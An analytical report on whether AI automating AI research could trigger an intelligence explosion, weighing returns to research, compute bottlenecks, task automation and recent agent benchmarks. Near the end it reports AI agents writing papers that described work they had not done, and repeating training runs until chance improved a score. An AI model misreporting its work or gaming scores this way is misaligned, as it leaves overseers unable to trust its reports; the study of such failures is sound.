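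The rule that r must exceed 1 assumes that total research effort grows in proportion to efficiency. If effort grows by only 0.5 per cent for each 1 per cent gain in efficiency, r has to exceed 2. That could happen if people still do part of the research, or if experiments need chips that extra AI labour can't replace. (Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation is that the whole loop was still too weak in 2026.) But better methods can produce cleverer AI researchers as well as more of them. If effort grew by 1.25 per cent for each 1 per cent gain in efficiency, r would only have to exceed 0.8.

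The elasticities can also change. If a company's software already runs its chips at half their theoretical speed, better code can at most double that speed, however good the AI that writes it. But other kinds of algorithms have improved by many orders of magnitude and may have much further to go.

Feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate growth on their own can also be strong enough together. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) work out when this happens for several technologies that speed up each other's development. They use a matrix to record how strongly each technology speeds up its own development and that of the others. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1. Suppose that 1 per cent better software speeds up software research by 0.8 per cent and chip research by 0.3 per cent, and that 1 per cent better chips speed up chip research by 0.8 per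 cent and software research by 0.3 per cent. Growth in either technology would fade if the other stood still. If both improve together, the largest eigenvalue is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, so growth in both accelerates.

In Bostrom's terms, with efficiency standing in for intelligence, the exponent p that describes how recalcitrance responds to intelligence is 1/r − 1 when λ is 1. Recalcitrance is constant when r is 1. When r is above 1, it falls even though ideas are getting harder to find, because each doubling is twice as large a gain as the one before. If going from 100 to 200 takes more work than going from 50 to 100, but less than twice as much, the work per unit of gain has gone down.

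Under this translation, Bostrom's second case, in which recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence (p = −1), requires r to be infinite. That means ideas never get harder to find, so every doubling takes exactly as much research as the last. None of the evidence below supports an assumption that extreme.

### An explosion need not be fast

Suppose that research effort grows in step with efficiency, that λ is 1, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Each later doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but the AI workforce is twice as large, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

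| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Thousandfold gain after | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 27 years | Never |
| 0.95 | 4% longer | 71 months | Never |
| 1 | Same length | 60 months | Never |
| 1.05 | 3% shorter | 52 months | 15 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 38 months | 55 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 20 months | 20.5 months |

With r at 0.7, progress slows, and the tenth doubling of efficiency takes more than seven years. With r at 2, efficiency becomes infinite in under two years. Near the threshold of 1, it hardly matters for a long time which side r is on. Efficiency eventually becomes infinite with r at 1.05 and never does with r at 0.95, but the two cases reach a thousandfold gain only 19 months apart.

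The length of the first doubling matters at least as much as r. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that soon after AI can do all of AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers. If this cut the first doubling to one month, every time in the table would shrink by a factor of six. Even with an r of 0.7, efficiency would then rise 32-fold in ten months. An explosive process with an r of 1.2 and a six-month first doubling would take nearly three years to catch up. So a large, sudden jump could still come before progress slows, even if r is too low for endless acceleration.

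The infinities in the table depend on treating improvement as smooth. In the r = 2 row, the tenth doubling takes eight days, but training a new model can take months. Ord instead models improvement as a series of rounds and calls the length of a round the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so efficiency can grow faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite.

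Growth can reach infinity in a finite period only if generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into that period. Halving the time with each generation is fast enough, and the doublings in Solomonoff's example speed up this way. If generations instead last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, they don't shrink fast enough, because their total length grows without limit.

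Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time each round of self-improvement takes can get arbitrarily close to zero. On this view, progress accelerates as AI shortens the rounds from human to machine timescales. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress may settle into much faster exponential growth, then level off as the remaining improvements run out. Forethought points out that better algorithms also let training runs and experiments use less compute, so the rounds could get much shorter before they hit a limit. These positions are compatible, and neither establishes where the limit is.

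### Estimates of the return to research

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software. Their best data are on Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record how well each version plays and how many test games they run. Erdil and colleagues used the number of test games as their measure of research effort. From 255 measurements of playing strength between 2013 and 2024, they worked out how much less computing Stockfish needed over time to play equally well. They then fitted a version of the Jones model that allows for sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish adopted a neural network.

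The estimated r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, and the estimates of β and λ were 0.48 and 0.39. If research effort on chess programs grew in step with their efficiency, the direct effect would be 0.52 and the loop would add 0.39, for a total of 0.91. Because the total is below 1, progress would fade, though very slowly. However, an r of 1 is well within the margin of error.

For the other four fields, they had only a single figure for progress over several years or decades, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing papers on the subject. They started from a very broad guess for r, with a 90 per cent range of 0.03 to 37, and updated it using that figure.

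| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | r (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) |
| Logic solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) |

All four central estimates are above 1, but only the range for logic solvers excludes values below 1. That estimate rests on weak data. Its two-year doubling time was inferred from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and another paper's remark that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. The four estimates are best read as evidence about the past. They suggest that returns in software have been much higher than in the economy as a whole, but they don't establish whether those returns are above or below 1.

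Forethought looked more directly at language models. By one estimate, the computing needed to train a model of a given quality halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That leaves out improvements made after pretraining. By another, the cost of running a model of a given quality has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, but that includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson chose a figure between the two, 6 months, for both training and running. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing, which puts r above 1.

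They also note that this measures only efficiency. Turning GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT made it far more useful but not much cheaper to run, so an efficiency figure misses most of that improvement. If such improvements also help AI do research, the loop is stronger than the efficiency figures imply.

Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1 in their September 2026 paper. They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the ratio of their growth rates is 1. This is a working figure for a rough calculation, and they give no range.

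Dividing one growth rate by another can give a badly wrong answer. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and its testing by 23 per cent, which would give an r of 2.4, almost three times what Erdil and colleagues got by fitting the full model to the same data. The shortcut works when both quantities have grown steadily for a long time, but modern language models are too new for anyone to be confident that they have. An error of the same size in either direction would put Cunningham and colleagues' r anywhere from about 0.3 to 3. In the worked example, growth fades almost at once at the low end of that range and explodes in under a year and a half at the high end.

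### Why growth in chips and staff hides the answer

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually take the growth in models' capabilities, subtract what extra training compute would explain, and call the rest algorithmic progress. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect, but little public data on it exists for models released since 2024. A modest error in the amount subtracted can therefore greatly change the estimate of algorithmic progress.

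Research effort is no easier to measure. Staff at the leading AI companies have roughly doubled or tripled each year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. The right divisor is the growth in staff if researchers produce the progress, or the growth in chips if experiments do. The true figure is a mixture of the two, weighted by how much each input contributes, but companies don't publish what they spend on each.

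The choices of figures for efficiency and effort compound, so estimates of r vary widely. If efficiency triples each year and effort grows as fast as the chips, r is about 0.9. If efficiency grows tenfold, the highest published estimate, and effort only doubles, r is about 3.3. Serious researchers have put forward the figures behind both results.

It is also unclear whose effort to count. Suppose a method becomes 32 times more efficient while the number of specialists working on it grows 32-fold and the wider field they draw on only doubles. Then r is 1 if we count only the specialists and 5 if we count the whole field. This is a particular problem in young fields, where a small core group can grow very quickly. People may also move into a field because it is already making fast progress, so effort and progress can rise together even if the effort didn't cause all of the progress.

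More data of the same kind would be of limited help. Ord shows that, without assuming a particular formula for growth, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because returns that are low now could rise later, and returns that are high now could fall. An r above 1 is still evidence for acceleration, but only limited evidence. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Fermi, who knew when his nuclear pile would become self-sustaining because he understood neutrons and uranium. Someone who had only extrapolated from the neutron counts would have been badly surprised, and nobody understands AI research as well as Fermi understood the pile.

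An explosion driven by software alone would also have no precedent, because it would mean a huge increase in research labour while the number of chips stayed the same. So far AI companies have always added chips and researchers together, so we can't tell from their records how much of the progress the researchers would have made without the extra chips.

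## Would a fixed supply of computing power stop it?

Researchers usually can't tell whether an idea for improving AI will work until they try it, and trying it means training models on expensive chips. This is the basis of a powerful objection to an explosion driven by software alone. Suppose a company has a thousand AI systems doing research and enough chips for a hundred experiments a week. With a million systems, it could still run only a hundred experiments a week. The larger group would choose and design those experiments better, but once the experiments were as good as they could be, adding more systems wouldn't help. Progress would then get slower and slower, because ideas get harder to find and the number of experiments would stay the same.

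The supply of chips is growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But a takeoff lasting days or a few months would be over before many new chips arrived, so the objection that computing power is fixed matters most for the faster takeoffs Bostrom had in mind.

### How far can researchers replace chips?

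Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more compute per worker. When σ is zero, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The standard formula is a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

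Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total research effort, K is experimental compute and L is research labour, whether human or AI. The formula gives K and L equal weight. Both are set to 1 today, so Y is also 1, and K then stays fixed while L grows. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and L^ρ shrinks towards zero, so Y can never exceed 2^(σ/(1−σ)). That ceiling is 2 when σ is 0.5, and 16 when σ is 0.8. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = √(K × L), which has no ceiling.

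| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1,000,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | No limit |

When σ is 0.8, the first thousandfold increase in labour raises research effort about eightfold, and a second thousandfold increase less than doubles it. With ten times the labour, the rows for σ from 0.8 to 1 are hard to tell apart, so we would learn little about where the ceiling is from the early effects of automating research.

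Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude that if σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, progress can explode only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. In that case an unchanging human staff could also produce an explosion, which they consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies and the return to research, r, has to exceed 1.

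If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by the weight on labour must exceed 1, so with equal weights r must be above 2. If a company minimises its costs, labour's weight equals its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a weight of a third, r must be above 3, and most estimates of r are well below that.

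Even with a ceiling on research effort, progress could be fast at first. Suppose that today's research effort would double algorithmic efficiency in eight months, that r and λ are both 1, and that AI labour quickly raises research effort to a ceiling of 16 times today's level. The first doubling then takes two weeks, and efficiency rises 32-fold in under 16 months. But each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so a thousandfold gain takes 43 years.

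### What is the elasticity in AI research?

Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy mostly count against an explosion. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a range equivalent to a σ of about 0.45 to 0.87, or a ceiling of roughly 2 to 100. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7, which implies a ceiling of about 5.

Forethought argues that these figures are too low for AI research. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital typically varied about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey of eight human AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best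 employee instead of its median one. Longer-run estimates also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms take time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise a laboratory in days.

The first of these points also means that data covering a narrow range can't show that the ceiling is high. Forethought also finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers could speed up today's AI progress by no more than tenfold. This is a judgement about the ceiling itself, which is what's in dispute, although Forethought formed it partly by asking AI researchers what they could do with abundant labour.

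Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for AI research directly, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, and they measured how compute per employee changed with this relative price. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from company accounts and job listings, and compute prices from the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using. They estimated σ at 2.58, which is high enough for an explosion on fixed compute.

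Their second version assumes that companies need bigger experiments as their best models grow, because a result from a tiny model may not carry over to a huge one. It therefore counts the experiments a company can run near the size of its largest training runs, which is research compute divided by training compute. Such experiments have become more expensive relative to researchers because training runs have grown so much. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

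Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio from a 2024 news report about OpenAI. Under that assumption, every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, so we can't tell from the data how companies traded off experiments against researchers. The ratio is also doubtful. If final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, as Epoch AI estimates, the other work used about nine times as much compute as those runs, not a third as much. A constant error wouldn't affect the estimates of σ, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the ratio was constant.

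There is also evidence against the first version. If raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should have left the estimate of 2.58 roughly unchanged, and instead it fell to about zero. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the first version gave 0.89. They call this result qualitatively similar, but it is on the other side of the threshold of 1, and with equal weights it would cap progress at about 325 times today's pace. (An elasticity slightly above 1 is still well within its margin of error.)

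More statistics of this kind are unlikely to settle the question, because companies added researchers, chips and larger training runs at the same time. Experiments would be more useful. A company could give its research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each team improved an algorithm. Researchers could also test how many methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If most do, small experiments can replace large ones and compute is less of a bottleneck.

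Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising both labour and compute, using AI agents instead of human teams to reduce the cost. Their cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. All of these would be better evidence than the company records. But only a few companies could afford tests at the largest scale, and the effect of doubling a team is a poor predictor of the effect of multiplying it by a million.

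### Do better algorithms need bigger training runs?

Even if AI researchers found better algorithms on a fixed supply of chips, the algorithms might be of little use without larger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that language models' training efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without many of the period's main innovations, including the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which today's language models use. Most of the innovations improved efficiency less than twofold. Together they improved it only 7.9-fold, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold.

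They then compared the two designs at different sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the trend to the scale of 2023 models gives a 352-fold gain from switching to an early kind of Transformer. A 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between making a model larger and training it on more text gave another 3.7-fold gain, assuming that they had followed the old rule. This gain also grows with scale. Innovations that help equally at every scale gave only a 2.6-fold gain.

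The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 10.4 of those doublings. At a small, fixed scale, progress over the whole period might have been only 20-fold, which is slower than Moore's law. So most of the gain may have come from two changes that became more valuable as companies bought more compute, rather than from a steady stream of new algorithms.

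The largest models in these experiments had 29 million weights, so the 352-fold figure depends on extrapolating far beyond that size. The two changes still accounted for most of the total when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two designs' trends by 25 per cent. But the researchers ran no experiments on training data, and their study stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning produced models that reason at length.

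Later methods may depend on scale too. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network is active at a time. Gundlach and colleagues treated it as giving a constant twofold gain, but other studies found that the gain grew with scale and put it at 7-fold or 20-fold for large training runs. Reinforcement learning also seems to work poorly in small models, which may succeed too rarely to learn, though the evidence is only suggestive.

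Cunningham and colleagues use a simple model to show how dependence on scale could stall self-improvement. The usual assumption is that capability C is algorithmic efficiency A multiplied by training compute T. Their extreme alternative is

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000, just as in the usual model. But raising A from 100 to 1,000 leaves C at 10,000, because there isn't enough compute to take advantage of the better algorithms. With T fixed, C can't exceed T². AI researchers could go on improving the algorithms, but the improvements would no longer make the next AI researchers any more capable. If the company then doubled T to 200, C would jump to 40,000.

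However, researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to keep scaling. With their budgets growing several-fold a year, they had little reason to look for methods suited to a fixed amount of compute. An AI trying to improve itself on a fixed set of chips would have good reason to look for them. Cunningham and colleagues note that academic laboratories already do so to some extent, because they can't afford large training runs.

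This reply is plausible, and the slow progress that Gundlach and colleagues found at small scale doesn't refute it. They mostly tested changes that became standard in large models, so they could have missed methods that help only small ones. But the reply holds only if good small-scale methods exist, and nobody has shown that they do. The history of language models is therefore weaker evidence about progress on fixed compute than it seems. It is a reason to lower estimates of r that come from a period of rapid scaling, but it doesn't establish by how much.

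Algorithms' dependence on scale could even make an explosion more likely. Forethought suggests that each increase in compute may make a new set of algorithms worth finding. If training runs grow 100,000-fold before AI takes over the research, it might have many improvements left to find that would have been useless at today's scale. The chips needed to use them would already be in place, as in Bostrom's hardware overhang.

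### Getting more research out of the same chips

Like OpenAI, other companies spend most of their research compute on finding out what works, which leaves room for savings. Denain and Wu (2026) found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final training runs took 12.3 per cent of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies that had published their finances. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data, unreleased models and other research. Denain and Wu couldn't separate these, so the share for experiments alone is unknown.

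Better judgement could save some of that compute. If a company could identify the worse half of its experiments and stop them a tenth of the way through, it could run 1.8 times as many. But such savings have a limit. Even if OpenAI had known in advance exactly what would work, it could only have made its final training runs about ten times larger. Taking chips away from customers would help less. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for customers, so moving all of the customer spending to research and development would have increased that budget by only two-thirds.

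Smaller experiments are more promising because the computing power each one needs can keep falling. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many test models of a given ability. The number of experiments then grows along with AI labour, even with a fixed number of chips, and the ceilings in the table no longer apply.

This works only if researchers can learn what they need from models that are small compared with the latest models. A company can run at most a hundred experiments that each use 1 per cent of its compute, however efficient its algorithms are. Forethought replies that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, even though training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade, which has reduced the number of possible near-frontier experiments. The work of Gundlach and colleagues weakens this reply. If most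 of the measured progress came from using the Transformer at ever larger scales, it could have stayed steady even while researchers were finding fewer new ideas.

Some direct evidence also suggests that small experiments miss important ideas. A University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, reviewed past advances, ran some small tests, and found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A method whose benefit grows with scale can look mediocre in a small test, and some methods might even look harmful.

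On the other hand, Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage using only small models, by comparing the designs at several sizes. AI researchers could test thousands of candidate methods the same way, then save the large experiments for those with the best trends. Gundlach and colleagues had an easier task because they already knew which design had won, but their results suggest that small experiments can reveal a method whose advantage depends on large scale.

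More efficient inference would help in a different way. AI researchers run on chips too, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI researchers use a fifth of a laboratory's chips, halving the chips they need frees a tenth of the total, enough for 12.5 per cent more experiments. The company could instead run twice as many AI researchers, but the extra ones may have little to do. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, then almost stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars per run. This money paid for experiments as well as inference, so a shortage of chips doesn't explain why they stopped.

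Overall, Forethought thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which means a ceiling of at least 32. It gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone could be worth a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year. It also expects that, for σ in this range, compute would make little difference early on, when AI has increased research labour by up to a thousandfold. The formula only partly supports this. If σ is 0.83 rather than 1, research effort is slightly lower with ten times the labour (2.8 times today's instead of 3.2), but only about a third as high with a thousand times the labour (10 times today's instead of 32).

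More recent forecasts don't settle the question either. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), 49 per cent of simulations produce self-sustaining acceleration with compute and human staff held fixed. But the model includes only the inference compute that runs the AI researchers. It therefore assumes that neither experiments nor training runs hold progress back, and the true chance is lower if either does.

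## Would the research tasks AI does badly slow everything else?

Suppose a project takes a team of researchers 100 days, and AI can do 90 days of the work almost instantly. The team still needs 10 days for the rest, so the project goes 10 times as fast. If AI can do 99 days of the work, it goes 100 times as fast. In general, if AI does a fraction *a* of the work instantly, the project goes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

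The speed-up is smaller if AI takes time to do its part or if people have to check its work. If AI does its 90 days of work ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, which is only about five times as fast as before. If the AI is instant but the team spends five days checking the results, the project takes 15 days. At Anthropic, human review became a new bottleneck once Claude was writing much more code.

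Most of the potential speed-up therefore comes from the last few tasks. Automating the first 90 per cent of the work makes research 10 times as fast, and automating the next 9 per cent raises that to 100 times. Each of these gains happens only once, so research keeps getting faster only if the part that needs people keeps shrinking.

### More tasks and more AI workers

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a model of economic growth on a similar idea. Producing anything requires many tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. As machines take over some tasks and make them cheap, the tasks that still need people account for a growing share of the total cost and eventually limit growth. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

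Tadepalli applies this model to AI research, with computing power in place of the economists' capital. Simpler models add all research labour into a single total, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and so separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power can do on those tasks, which determines the size of the AI workforce.

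The elasticity of substitution, σ, here measures how well one research task can replace another. If σ is zero, unlimited AI labour gives the same speed-ups as Amdahl's law. If σ is 0.5, tasks can replace each other to some extent. Running many more experiments, for example, might partly make up for choosing them less carefully. The formula is then

R = 1 / (a²/X + (1 − a)²)

R is research output as a multiple of what the human staff could produce alone, a is the share of tasks that AI can do, and X is the amount of AI labour for each unit of human labour. The formula stops applying when there is so little AI labour per automated task that people would add more to output by helping with those tasks. R is then 1 + X.

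| Share of tasks AI can do | 10 times as much AI labour as human | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11 | 55 | 93 | 100 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 926 | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 11 | 101 | 1,001 | 1,000,000 |

If AI becomes more efficient but can't do any new tasks, research moves along a row and reaches the limit at the end. If AI can do more tasks but becomes no more efficient, research moves down a column. It may speed up a lot at first, as it does with 1,000 times as much AI labour, but it levels off at 1 + X because the AI workforce isn't growing. Research can keep speeding up only if AI improves in both ways.

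Tadepalli therefore finds that, if computing power and human staff are fixed, an explosion requires each doubling of cumulative research to more than double both efficiency and the limit in the last column. It doesn't require full automation. AI never does every task in this model, but the human share has to shrink fast enough.

Tadepalli estimates that the return to research, r, is 1.07 for efficiency in running models rather than training them. This efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the staff of AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year.

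The capability return is harder to estimate, because nobody has published a list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. The longest time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and an earlier study attributes 46 per cent of such growth to better software. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. The resulting capability return is 3.45 with σ at 0.61, and it would still be about 1.35 if σ were zero.

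On these figures, the tasks AI can't do are not the main obstacle. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. The capability condition alone held in 37 per cent of them, the efficiency condition alone in 7 per cent, and both in 49 per cent. Tadepalli warns that the 49 per cent isn't the probability of an explosion, since the simulations draw on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The growth rate of efficiency alone accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, and all the other inputs together for 24 per cent.

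The capability estimate depends on the strong assumption that tasks are hard for AI only because they are long. In the model, an AI with a 12-hour time horizon can do every task shorter than 12 hours and none that are longer. But deciding whether to trust a surprising result might take a person ten minutes and still be beyond an AI that can complete a programming task that would take a person a day. If the remaining human work consists of tasks like that, doubling the time horizon won't automate 60 per cent of it. The task lengths also come from 96 tasks in METR's tests, which may not resemble the mix of work at an AI company.

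### Growth spurts

AI might also speed up only some kinds of research. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could cause a "growth spurt" that looks like the start of an explosion and then ends. Suppose that building a model requires two processes, each with its own computing cost. Overall efficiency A then depends on the efficiency of the two processes, A₁ and A₂:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI can improve A₂ but not A₁. Suppose the first process initially uses 1 unit of computing power and the second uses 99.

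| Improvement in A₂ | Total cost | Gain in overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| 10-fold | 10.9 | 9.2-fold |
| 100-fold | 1.99 | 50-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 1.10 | 91-fold |
| Unlimited | 1 | 100-fold |

The first tenfold improvement in A₂ raises overall efficiency almost tenfold, but the third less than doubles it. During the first stage, progress could meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, and someone who measured only overall efficiency would have little warning that progress was about to stall. Progress would then pick up only if AI began to improve the first process too.

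The size of the spurt depends on how many units each process uses at the start. If each had used 50 units, AI could at most have doubled overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, as when engineers make a finished model run faster. They expect it to help less with new network designs, which take more resources to test. They suggest tracking which kinds of algorithm AI improves most.

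### What happens when the question is open

AI is already very good at research that has a clear score. Nam, Yoon and colleagues report in *ScientistTwo* (2026) that Google's ScientistTwo system beat the best human result on 86 of 107 problems from recent papers. The average improvement was 25 per cent. AI reviewers also rated its papers higher than the average accepted paper at two leading AI conferences, but one of those reviewers, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, had recommended accepting early drafts of AI-written papers that human experts later rejected.

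Those rejections came from a test that gives the AI agent no score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) introduced this kind of test, called a shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a paper that isn't yet public, and the researchers who wrote the paper grade its attempt as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

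They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. One was about the personas language models can take on and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, rented chips and internet access.

The authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas were similar to the authors' own. They went wrong when those ideas ran into problems. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, after only small experiments. With 110 hours left, it committed to a paper arguing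 that the kind of detector it had been looking for couldn't exist.

Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Their AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were grading an AI's work. Some of the researchers were also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they disclosed this. But the scores were so low that biased grading is unlikely to explain them. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, most of the same problems appeared.

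Newer models have done better on other open-ended problems without solving them. For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), scientists, most of them from American national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15. None of the 135 resulting papers met every requirement, and 114 failed an integrity check, often because they described work the agents hadn't done.

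The pass mark was strict. Nearly all the papers lacked some required file or record, while 83 missed the scientific targets. The share of individual requirements met gives a better idea of progress. Claude Opus 4.8 met 60 per cent of the requirements specific to each problem, Claude Opus 5.5 met 80 per cent and GPT-6 Astra met 84 per cent. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, and Opus 4.8 on none. (GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its own scores deserve some suspicion.)

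*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that was closer to the work of an AI company. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a post-training method. The target was a method humans had recently invented, which neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gains, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and Fable 5's achieved none. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score.

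GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 then tried the same task and fell short of the human paper's results, even though their training data probably included the paper. AI may therefore still lack some engineering skill as well as judgement, because these models seem to have known the right idea but couldn't make it work as effectively.

The most recent results are similar. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported in November that five models had all missed the target on a set of 25 machine-learning research challenges, where the agents developed their own experiments and measures of success. The same month, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

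### Research judgement

Researchers often use "taste" for the ability to tell which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing. Anthropic tested part of this ability using records of its own researchers working with Claude. It found 129 moments, from January to March 2026, when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It gave various Claude models the work up to that point and asked them to suggest a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done.

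Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. But Anthropic had picked moments when the human choice could have been better. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The rise to 64 per cent is therefore evidence that Claude's judgement improved, but not that it was better than the researchers'.

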